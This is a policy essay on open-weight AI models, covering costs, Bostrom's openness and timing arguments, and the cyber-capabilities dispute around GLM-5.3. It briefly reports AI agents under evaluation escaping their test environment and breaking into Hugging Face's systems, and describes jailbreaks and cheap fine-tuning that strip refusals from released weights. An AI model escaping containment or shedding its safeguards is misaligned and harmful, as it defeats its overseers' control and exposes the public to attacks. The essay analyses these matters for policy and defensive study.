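Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than any ordinary computer has. Smaller open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, can run on consumer hardware, but they are less capable. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that large models need graphics processors for as long as people use them, and that research funders seldom pay for this. Computing capacity is also a constraint. After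 launching K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because demand exceeded its capacity.

An organisation also needs staff who can install the model, test it on the organisation's work and monitor it. Taboga thinks only a small minority of buyers of AI services could turn published weights into a working service. Everyone else pays for a finished product, with search, security and customer support built around the model. Hosting companies provide some of this for open models, so people without expertise can still benefit from the lower prices. They then depend on a supplier, but can more easily switch to another host of the same model.

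These costs are one reason to doubt the comparison with open-source software. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that the record of open-source software is an unreliable guide to what open AI models will deliver. A small program costs almost nothing to run, and a programmer who finds a mistake can often correct the faulty line and share the correction. An outsider can report a model's bad behaviour, but its weights contain no faulty line to correct, so removing the behaviour usually means more training, which may cause new problems elsewhere.

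Open-weight models also differ from open-source software in who makes them. Volunteers write some open-source software in their spare time, while all the heavily used models in Nagle and Yue's data came from companies. Taboga describes open-weight models as products of expensive training that companies publish for strategic reasons. If a company's strategy changes, it can keep its next model closed, and volunteers are unlikely to be able to afford a replacement. People who rely on open models would keep the old ones but could fall steadily behind.

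This difference does not affect the argument from non-rival goods, because weights are as easy to copy as code. But because of it, AI may not repeat the savings that Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou attributed to open-source software, and a community of users may not maintain a model after its developer loses interest.

Bostrom also questioned who benefits. He thought free software could have some equalising effect if people have the hardware and skill to use it and it meets their needs. But open-source software tends to suit technically sophisticated users. If it displaces easier-to-use commercial products, people with both low incomes and few technical skills might gain little or even lose. They may well find a closed developer's free chatbot more useful than free model weights.

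A local business could still use the weights to build a simple app in a language that the large companies ignore, and its customers would need no special skills. Bostrom's doubt depends heavily on how often this happens. The OpenRouter studies don't measure this, because their data cover the companies that buy tokens, not the people who use the products.

### Bostrom's near-term verdict

Despite this doubt, Bostrom judged the short-term effects of greater openness to be mostly beneficial in expectation. His firmest conclusion was that somewhat more voluntary openness by developers about basic research and process innovations (better methods rather than new products) would probably do net good in the near and medium term. He was unsure whether openness imposed by regulation or changing norms would speed up progress, since it might weaken the incentive to invest in research. He also suggested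 exceptions for particular applications, such as the code for autonomous weapons. He expected AI to bring large economic gains across many sectors, and thought these would outweigh the harm from lost jobs or greater inequality, as the gains from earlier automation had. He also saw possible benefits in military use, surveillance and hacking that seemed at least as plausible as the harms in each area.

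This verdict rested on what AI was like in 2016. Bostrom expected opening existing research to have little effect because so much of it was already public. That is no longer true of the leading models, so publishing one today would have a much larger effect, with greater potential benefits and harms. He also treated near-term AI as a continuation of ordinary automation, and had in mind mainly general algorithms and code, which somebody would have to develop further before they could do much good or harm. A modern open-weight model comes already trained, so users, including criminals, can put it to work the day they download it. One such model, Kimi K3, ranked second among the models Taboga compared on a test of long office projects that involve producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos.

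## Does openness speed up AI progress, and would that be good?

The case for free access assumes that someone has already trained the model. Whether anyone trains the next one depends partly on what they expect to earn from it, so the effect of openness on progress is harder to determine than its effect on access. People also disagree about whether it would be good if openness brought advanced AI sooner.

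### Why sharing can weaken the reward for research

The main argument that openness slows progress goes back to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. When a company publishes an idea, competitors who paid nothing for the research can use it and undercut the company that funded it. A company therefore needs some market power to recover its costs. The resulting high prices shut out some users today but also pay for new products. Economists call this longer-run benefit dynamic efficiency.

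In the earlier example of five organisations that each wanted a language model, the developer earned $3,260 by keeping its model closed. If training had cost $3,000, the developer would have made a profit of $260 and gone ahead. If the law had also required it to publish the weights at once, competing hosts would have pushed its margin to zero, and it would not have trained the model. The hospital and the law firm would then have lost the $4,280 they gained even at the high price.

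Bostrom thought that wider access could make up for slightly slower progress, but that society would probably lose far more from a large slowdown than it would gain from free access, especially over many years.

Openness also removes some obstacles to research. Inventors spend less on negotiating over patents, and laboratories repeat less of each other's work. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, gives a recent example in his newsletter Interconnects. His article *Kimi K3* traces part of that model's design to methods that academics had published from late 2024 onwards. By mid-2026 the Chinese company Moonshot was using a version of them close to the frontier. It reported that its design changes and better training had together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. Openness about ideas helped here, and would have helped even if nobody had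 released any weights.

### What a developer gains from research it shares

Companies also have selfish reasons to do research that they then give away. Bostrom lists several.

A company that does original research builds what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use other people's discoveries. This gives companies a reason to do their own research even under complete openness, since a company that only reads papers may not be able to act on them.

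The inventor also has a head start, because copying takes time and effort. It can profit before others catch up, or from being the first to know that something has become possible. But weights are much easier to copy than ideas. A competitor may need months to turn a paper into a product, while a hosting company can offer a published model almost immediately. Moonshot kept a short head start by launching K3 about eleven days before the date it had set for releasing the weights.

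A third reason is that companies find it easier to recruit if they let researchers publish, since researchers like to build a reputation by showing other employers what they can do. Bostrom expected this to matter most for talented young researchers. The ability to publish seems to matter less now. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in November 2026 that most of the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, although the leading companies publish less than they used to.

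Finally, a company may own a complementary asset, something that becomes more valuable when others use the invention. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore. It profits from its own deposits even if every competitor copies the method. A software company can likewise give away a program and charge for support.

### Nvidia's bet on open models

The most important complementary asset in AI is Nvidia's chips, which most developers use. Open models need chips to run. When Nvidia launched a small open model in August 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that free AI increases demand for chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026).

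Nvidia also has a defensive motive. If a few closed developers dominate AI, they will be large enough to design their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's, which many smaller companies running open models could not easily do. The newsletter A Letter a Day puts Nvidia's investment in open-weight research at $26 billion, though it is a weak source for such a large sum. A senior person at another AI company described Huang as an enemy of the leading laboratories because he wanted models to become commodities.

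On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report on what his resignation put in doubt. Nvidia had been discussing investments in Thinking Machines Lab and Groq, a partnership with Reflection AI, and the $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face. Elon Musk claimed that many of Huang's deals were handshake agreements and that some would fall through. Huang had also lobbied against US restrictions on Chinese open models.

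In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) argued that Nvidia's financial interest in open models had not changed, but that Huang's generous funding would very likely end. He was at least as worried about losing Huang's political protection.

Nvidia has since tried to reassure people. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, repeated the company's commitment to open models and spoke of the Hugging Face purchase as going ahead, as IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026) reported. In December Nvidia announced more open models, including Nemotron 4 Super, according to Martindale's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (2026). These models must have been in development before Huang left, so they are weak evidence of what Nvidia will fund next.

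Complementary assets can clearly pay for a lot of open research. But the amount depends on how executives judge an indirect and distant return, and a new chief executive could judge it differently even if the economics stayed the same.

### One developer's choice and a rule for everyone

The argument from Schumpeter and Arrow applies most directly to a rule that makes every developer share, such as a law, a change in patent rights or a strong professional norm. Such a rule lowers what every company can expect to earn from research, which is why Bostrom was unsure about imposed openness.

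If a single laboratory chooses to share more than is good for its profits, other companies can build on what it publishes while still keeping their own discoveries secret and selling them. Bostrom assumed that the money the laboratory gave up would otherwise have been spent on something that did not affect technology, such as its owners' consumption. Under that assumption, voluntary openness is more likely to speed progress than a rule requiring it.

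Even so, giving innovations away can slow progress. Bostrom cites a 2003 model of economic growth by Gilles Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist pays for innovations and makes them free. A free product takes customers from companies that sell something similar, so some of them give up research they would otherwise have done. For some values of the model's parameters, the philanthropist displaces more innovation than they contribute, and both growth and welfare fall. For example, a charity might release one free translation system, leading three companies to cancel projects that would each have produced a better one. The model shows that this could happen under certain conditions, but not how often it does.

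This helps explain why Bostrom's support for voluntary openness centred on basic research and better methods. A new training method can help every company improve its products, whereas an open-weight model competes with those products. His support therefore does not easily extend to open-weight releases, which people now argue about most.

### Do open weights slow AI down?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks open weights slow AI down. He posted his reactions to Moonshot's Kimi K3 on X on 17 July 2026, the day after its launch (reproduced in full in onusoz, 2026). He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on things like data centres. He was surprised that self-described accelerationists, who want faster technological progress, were so enthusiastic about them.

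Ball had described part of the mechanism in a June essay that Willison (2026) quotes. A leading laboratory recovers its costs in the few months when its model is among the best available, before competitors catch up and its profit margins shrink. If a free model catches up sooner, the laboratory has less time to earn the money back, and investors have less reason to fund the next training run. In a later debate, according to cloudmagazin (2026), he thought open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones but slow development at the frontier.

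Lambert agreed with Ball about the effect on investment. He said the closed laboratories have smaller profits to reinvest and also find it harder to raise money because investors expect them to be worth less in the long run. But he did not expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He also thought the slowdown would be good for society, because open models would spread AI through the economy while slower progress at the frontier would leave more time to deal with dangerous new capabilities.

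Others reject the premise. Tunguz (2026) argues that competition tends to speed innovation, and points out that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models while Moonshot has introduced a new design. A company whose old model no longer earns much has a strong reason to build a better one, if it can still raise the money. *Open-source communism* objects that Ball applies ordinary market intuitions to open source, which has historically behaved differently. This objection is weaker for AI, because the leading open models are made by companies rather than volunteers.

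Free weights can also push prices down only so far. Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that running any model costs money, whoever made it, so a closed laboratory never has to compete with a price of zero. Lambert added in November that chips were so scarce that companies hosting open models were hardly competing on margins. Chips were scarce partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. So four months after K3, the companies Ball expected to suffer were still expanding fast. They might have expanded faster without K3, and some of the orders were probably older than it, but their expansion is hard to reconcile with a large and immediate effect.

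Ball works for a company that would benefit from weaker open competition, and Lambert has spent years on open models, so their agreement on the direction of the effect is some evidence for it. Neither estimates its size. The mechanism also applies to any close competitor, including a closed one, so the question is how much open weights add to competition that would exist anyway. I expect open weights to slow the frontier modestly and speed up adoption behind it, but the evidence is also consistent with no slowing at all.

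Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has proposed a different way openness could slow AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory wants to arrive first and win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all three. In the model, the laboratories take 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

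Gan then supposes that every laboratory publishes every finding at once. None can get ahead, so they no longer gain anything by moving faster. Each laboratory's research also makes every other laboratory's models more dangerous, so each takes account of the whole risk it creates. In the model, they slow to the 69-month pace without a rule about speed. Gan acknowledges that real openness is very different, because laboratories release things late, keep some research private and face foreign rivals who can use what they publish. The 18 months is also an assumption taken from a scenario, not a measurement. The result is interesting mainly because it depends on every laboratory sharing everything, which no current developer comes close to doing.

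### How much risk is a year worth?

If openness does speed up AI, whether this is good depends partly on whose interests count. A person-affecting view gives priority to people alive now, while an impersonal view counts all welfare equally, including that of people who may live thousands of years from now.

Waiting longer for superintelligence is bad for people alive today. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that almost 1% of the population dies each year, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. In a 2026 working paper on timing, he says that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.75% of a world population of roughly 8.3 billion.

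These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much extra extinction risk would be worth accepting for superintelligence to arrive a year sooner. The estimate assumes that superintelligence would end all such deaths as soon as it arrived, and that everyone alive would then have an equally long and good life ahead. Arriving a year sooner would let 62 million more people live to benefit. Each added percentage point of extinction risk would mean 83 million deaths on average, since it is a 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people. The lives saved would therefore equal the expected deaths if the added risk were 0.75 percentage points, or about one point using Bostrom's rounder figure.

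Less optimistic assumptions lower this number. If superintelligence prevented only 80% of deaths, the break-even risk would be 0.6 points. It would be lower still if new treatments took years to reach people. The assumption about ageing matters most. If AI cured an 85-year-old's cancer but didn't stop ageing, that person might gain a few years, while the average person would lose about forty to extinction. The calculation also treats a life of 1,000 years as ten times as valuable as one of 100, which many people would dispute.

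The break-even risk is much lower on an impersonal view. Suppose humanity could survive for another million years at its present size. Extinction would destroy all of that, while advanced AI arriving a year sooner would add about one good year. The break-even risk is then one in a million, or 0.0001 percentage points, 7,500 times smaller than before. The million years is illustrative, but any long future gives a similar result. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

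An impersonal view does not always favour delay, because superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war, and delay prolongs exposure to them. Under a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, it is worth continuing to wait as long as another year raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. If that yearly risk were 0.1%, it would be worth waiting a year to raise the chance of success from 80% to 80.1%. For someone who cares only about people alive now, the death rate replaces the catastrophe risk, and the chance would have to rise to at least 80.6%.

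Bostrom also suggested that openness in particular could leave the world less prepared, because researchers already share most of their safety work. More openness would therefore mainly help the rest of AI research, and safety could fall behind.

### Bostrom's 2026 argument about timing

Bostrom (2026) develops the person-affecting side in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who might die during the operation but will die of the disease without it.

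His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

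The 97% is the risk of death at which launching now and never launching give the same expected years of life, but few people would accept even a 90% chance of death for a small chance of living for centuries. A much safer launch in ten years would also usually be better than either option. Bostrom's later models therefore allow for delay, during which safety research lowers the risk but people go on dying. They also allow for people who care less about the distant future, or who value extra years less once they already have many.

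In these models, the best delay is often a few years or less. It is longest when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If the research progresses very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely progresses, waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a complete system to test. He therefore often favours being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely.

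The timing models greatly overstate how many lives would be lost during a pause of a year or two, because they turn an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The actual share of people who die in a year is less than a third of that, because much of the world's population is young. The difference matters less over several decades, since people age. With the real death rate, the best pause would presumably be longer.

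*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has had angry critics. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls it an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. On the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that the paper assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would still quote it to argue for going faster.

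Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. In a note accompanying *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he also said that he had planned an impersonal analysis and might never write it. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but the paper is incomplete as advice to governments. Most people care at least somewhat about whether humanity has a future, and the calculation above suggests that even a little weight on the impersonal view could change the answer.

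### Why Bostrom ranked speed below competition

In 2017 Bostrom thought the effect of openness on the speed of AI progress was less important than its effect on how close the race between developers would be. He did not expect somewhat more openness to change much when superintelligence arrives. But a closer race could leave the leading developer too little time to make its system safe.

His 2026 paper supports this ranking, although it is barely about openness. In it, he argues that a small change in the length of the final pause probably matters more than an equal change in when the technology becomes available.

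By the break-even calculation, if greater openness brought superintelligence forward by a month, that would justify only about 0.06 percentage points of added extinction risk, even for someone who cared only about people alive today and accepted all the optimistic assumptions. If the same openness also took away the leader's chance to pause, the added risk could easily be larger than that. And if Ball is right that open weights slow frontier progress, openness may not bring superintelligence forward at all.

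## Does open release help attackers or defenders more?

Open models can do harm long before anyone is close to building superintelligence. A hospital can use open weights to analyse its records privately, but a criminal can use the same weights to search for flaws in the hospital's software. Whether a release makes people safer overall depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, which varies greatly with the kind of attack.

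### What decides the balance

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing AI research makes misuse more likely and when it helps people prevent it. Publication gives attackers little help if they already have the knowledge, would soon have discovered it themselves, or lack the skill to apply it. It helps defenders a lot if they learn something new from it, can find a solution, and can get that solution to everyone who is exposed.

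On this account, publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser customarily tells the maker privately, then publishes the details after the maker has had time to fix it, often 90 days. The maker writes one fix and sends it to every user over the internet. When the details are published, attackers learn about a flaw that most of their targets no longer have, and other programmers learn to avoid the same mistake. Keeping the flaw secret would have been risky, because someone else might have found and used it.

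Now suppose the publication explains how to make a virus spread more easily. Immune systems can't be patched like software, so protecting people may require a new vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. This was extraordinarily quick, yet most of the world's population had to wait until well into 2021 or later for a dose. Defenders could learn as much as attackers from such a publication and still end up worse off, because they can't act on it fast enough.

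Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that lessons from publishing software flaws carry over to AI. Publishing a flaw reveals one problem to fix, but a released model may help people find thousands of flaws in other people's programs, and someone has to correct each one. It may also help with fraud, which exploits people's trust in a familiar voice or a patient correspondent, and no company can patch that.

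### How much does a release add?

The effect of a release also depends on what attackers could do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, recommend judging releases by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that baseline. Showing that a chatbot can explain something dangerous about a virus, for example, is weak evidence of marginal risk if a search engine gives the same explanation. They start from a specific threat and ask how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. Then they look for evidence of how much risk the release adds, ask how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Most of the earlier misuse studies they examined left out part of this analysis.

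The same release can be harmless in one year and dangerous in another. The numbers below are invented. The figures for each release already account for attacks that defenders prevent by using the model.

| Release | Attacks a year without it | Attacks a year with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |
| Strong model, ahead of every free alternative | 1,000 | 1,600 | 600 |
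| The same strong model, a year later | 1,300 | 1,320 | 20 |

By the last row, other developers have published similar models. Attacks have gone up in any case, and one more model makes little difference.

Reassuring evidence about open models can go out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that alarm about open models may exceed the threat, and cites a July 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3 by the US and UK safety institutes. K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. But in August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which built complete attacks on the same benchmark.

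A release's marginal risk should be measured against what attackers can already obtain. An open model can therefore add risk even if an equally powerful closed model exists, because the closed model may refuse to help criminals. Small increases in risk also add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a slightly better model, each may correctly report that its release adds only 50 attacks a year, even though the ten releases together add 500. Marginal risk is therefore more useful for judging a single release than for setting a policy that covers all of them.

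### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the leading companies argued publicly about which side open weights favour. According to PPC Land, officials in the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models, for instance by making American companies that host them guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked each attempt, but the balance inside the administration was shifting towards restriction.

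Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, defends open models. PPC Land counted 77 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, but not Anthropic.

The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they opposed prohibition. They argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also claimed that open models make safeguards easier to develop, because many researchers can examine how the models behave and improve them. Closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

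Three days later Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted controls on chips and distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thought the testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

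Amodei agreed with many of the letter's points on access and competition. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

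The signatories' claim about safeguards relies on the comparison with open-source software, which is weak here too. Linux users want its fixes, but someone who plans to misuse a model does not want its safeguards and can keep using a copy without them. Open weights help researchers invent better safeguards, but those mostly protect people who would not have misused the model.

There is better evidence that open release helps defenders. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, its questions triggered closed models' security filters, so it used an open model, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar case in which Claude Fable 5's safeguards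 flagged a request for a security scan. Developers of closed models have trouble telling defenders from attackers because both ask the same questions. Special access for verified defenders would solve part of this problem, but only for organisations that enrol before they need it.

Amodei's proposal is also closer to a restriction than it first appears. Anyone can modify open weights, so a meaningful test has to measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed. If a very capable model fails that test, and no safeguard survives release, a rule that allowed release only after passing would keep its weights private. The two sides then disagree about how dangerous a model must be to fail, and who decides. Both have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with open models and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that depend on them.

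### Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3

The dispute soon had a test case in Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. When the company launched the model on 14 August, it held back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. OpenAI had signed the July letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, reacted to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

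On 29 September, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected defenders since April because the model could build sophisticated attacks by itself. All the targets existed only for the tests and ran in isolated environments. In one test, the models had to write complete exploits (working attacks that use a flaw) for known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser. Another test consisted of 100 tasks on open-source programs. The table adds results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's.

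| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | How the tester counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, run by Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Complete exploits only |
| 100 tasks on open-source programs, run by Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% | Complete control of the program |
| ExploitBench, run by CAISI | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
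| ExploitGym, run by CAISI | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |

Anthropic's results make GLM-5.3 look almost equal to its rival, and CAISI's make it look far behind. Vonk attributes the difference to the ways of counting, but the choice of rival probably matters too. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced more than five months earlier, while CAISI compared it with the best American scores and put it about four months behind overall. GLM-5.3 could therefore match the leading model from April and still trail the one from September. The gap Anthropic found is also small enough to be chance, given how few attempts succeeded.

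GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 is clearer. In Anthropic's test on open-source programs, GLM-5.2 scored zero, as did Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the two roughly equal in cyber ability. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits.

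The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code for the model to find, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the company examined. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code in the same way. Tests on well-known programs may therefore overstate how well a model can find flaws in unfamiliar ones.

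Memorization cannot explain all of GLM-5.3's results, because the model also found flaws that nobody had published. An Anthropic researcher left it working on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour attending to it. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack, which Anthropic reported to the maintainer.

The research organisation Epoch AI studied a different danger, the delay between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 used this delay to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions they tried. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, and a similar sum spent on Chrome produced no working attack. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then fixed another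 flaw that the model had relied on. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models favour attackers overall. Their experiment could support either side, since it showed that an attacker with modest means could break into a major browser but also led to a fix that made the browser safer.

### Did the predicted harm arrive?

The more serious criticism of Anthropic's position is based on events outside the laboratory. In early October Lambert argued that if Mythos had leaked in April as an open model, the world would have been "more or less fine". Prominent people had predicted much worse, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert noted that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed.

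So many critical flaws in widely used software then came to light that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written at the end of the month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step, since an attacker who can break into a browser still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

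The evidence so far counts against the most alarming forecasts about software, but it does not show that GLM-5.3 was harmless. Two months is a short time to plan an attack, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, if any. A surge in discovered flaws is also ambiguous, because it can result from defenders working harder. The number of successful attacks that depended on an open model would be stronger evidence, but nobody has published a reliable count.

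### Can safeguards survive release?

Anthropic called GLM-5.3's safeguards lax. In simulated tests with 50 runs per variant, three simple techniques got past them in 64%, 92% and 100% of cases, while Fasano and colleagues report that such attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk explains that two of the techniques need a kind of control that users of Claude's service do not have. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the protection that closed access gives than of how well either company trained its model to refuse.

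Late in training, developers usually reward a model for refusing dangerous requests. The knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can weaken the refusals for far less than the original training cost. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 with about $4,400 of computing, and estimated that a practised team would need only about $1,200. The modified model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% before, and answered science questions as well as it had before. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release. Z.ai, the model's developer, had promised to reserve its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but it can enforce that only on its own service.

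Some researchers have tried to train model weights that resist tampering. A recent preprint found that no current method withstands every kind of attack, according to Newsroom America.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start seems more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained just as good at unrelated tasks. They also resisted further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also much smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might work out more of the removed material.

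Filtering requires the developer to recognise dangerous text in an enormous collection. Modular training tolerates more mistakes in this step. The developer steers dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the network during training, deletes that part before publishing the weights, and could keep the complete version for verified users. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues tested one form of this on small models. Relearning the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as relearning knowledge that a standard method had made a finished model forget. In his July post, Amodei mentions newer work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a promising way to make open models safer.

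Both methods work better for biology than for hacking. A model can program or write very well with little knowledge of dangerous viruses. But finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same skill as writing a good one, and few people would want an open model that could not program. Z.ai could have left out the special training in finding flaws, which might have made GLM-5.3 less dangerous, but probably by less than filtering can reduce the danger in biology.

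### Restricting access or preparing for the spread

If safeguards do not survive release, governments and developers can try to stop dangerous models from spreading, or they can make society harder to attack. Helen Toner, a Georgetown researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for the second approach in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a new capability spends a great deal, but better methods and chips soon make it cheaper for everyone else. Permanently preventing its spread would require ever tighter control over who may do research or use computers. Toner recommends strengthening defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

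Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think restrictions on models are hard to enforce and make society brittle, because everyone depends on a few developers never failing. They prefer resilience, which means reducing the damage from misuse no matter who has the model. Email filters, for example, can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

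Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, likewise wants to do more than deny attackers access to frontier models. Criminals already use AI to write malware, and he expects them to adapt open models to run long confidence scams with very little supervision. Withholding the next frontier model would not affect either activity.

For hacking, the buffer between closed and open models has been short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months later, around the end of August. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had already found with GLM-5.2 that open models trailed by four to seven months. Anthropic used the interval to let trusted defenders search critical software with Mythos, and they found more than 10,000 flaws. This was a head start, but finding a flaw protects no one until users install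 the fix. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can also help attackers, so Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out, and to send them faster.

Preparation and restriction also depend on each other more than their supporters tend to suggest. A developer that publishes a frontier model's weights on the day it launches gives defenders no time to prepare before the model is freely available. Suppose hospitals need twelve months to protect their equipment against a new kind of attack, and freely available models can carry it out after five. The hospitals are then exposed for seven months. Either finishing the work three months sooner or delaying the models by three months would reduce this to four. But a delay works only if every developer that could release such a model agrees to it, whereas a hospital can improve its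 defences whatever Z.ai or Meta decides.

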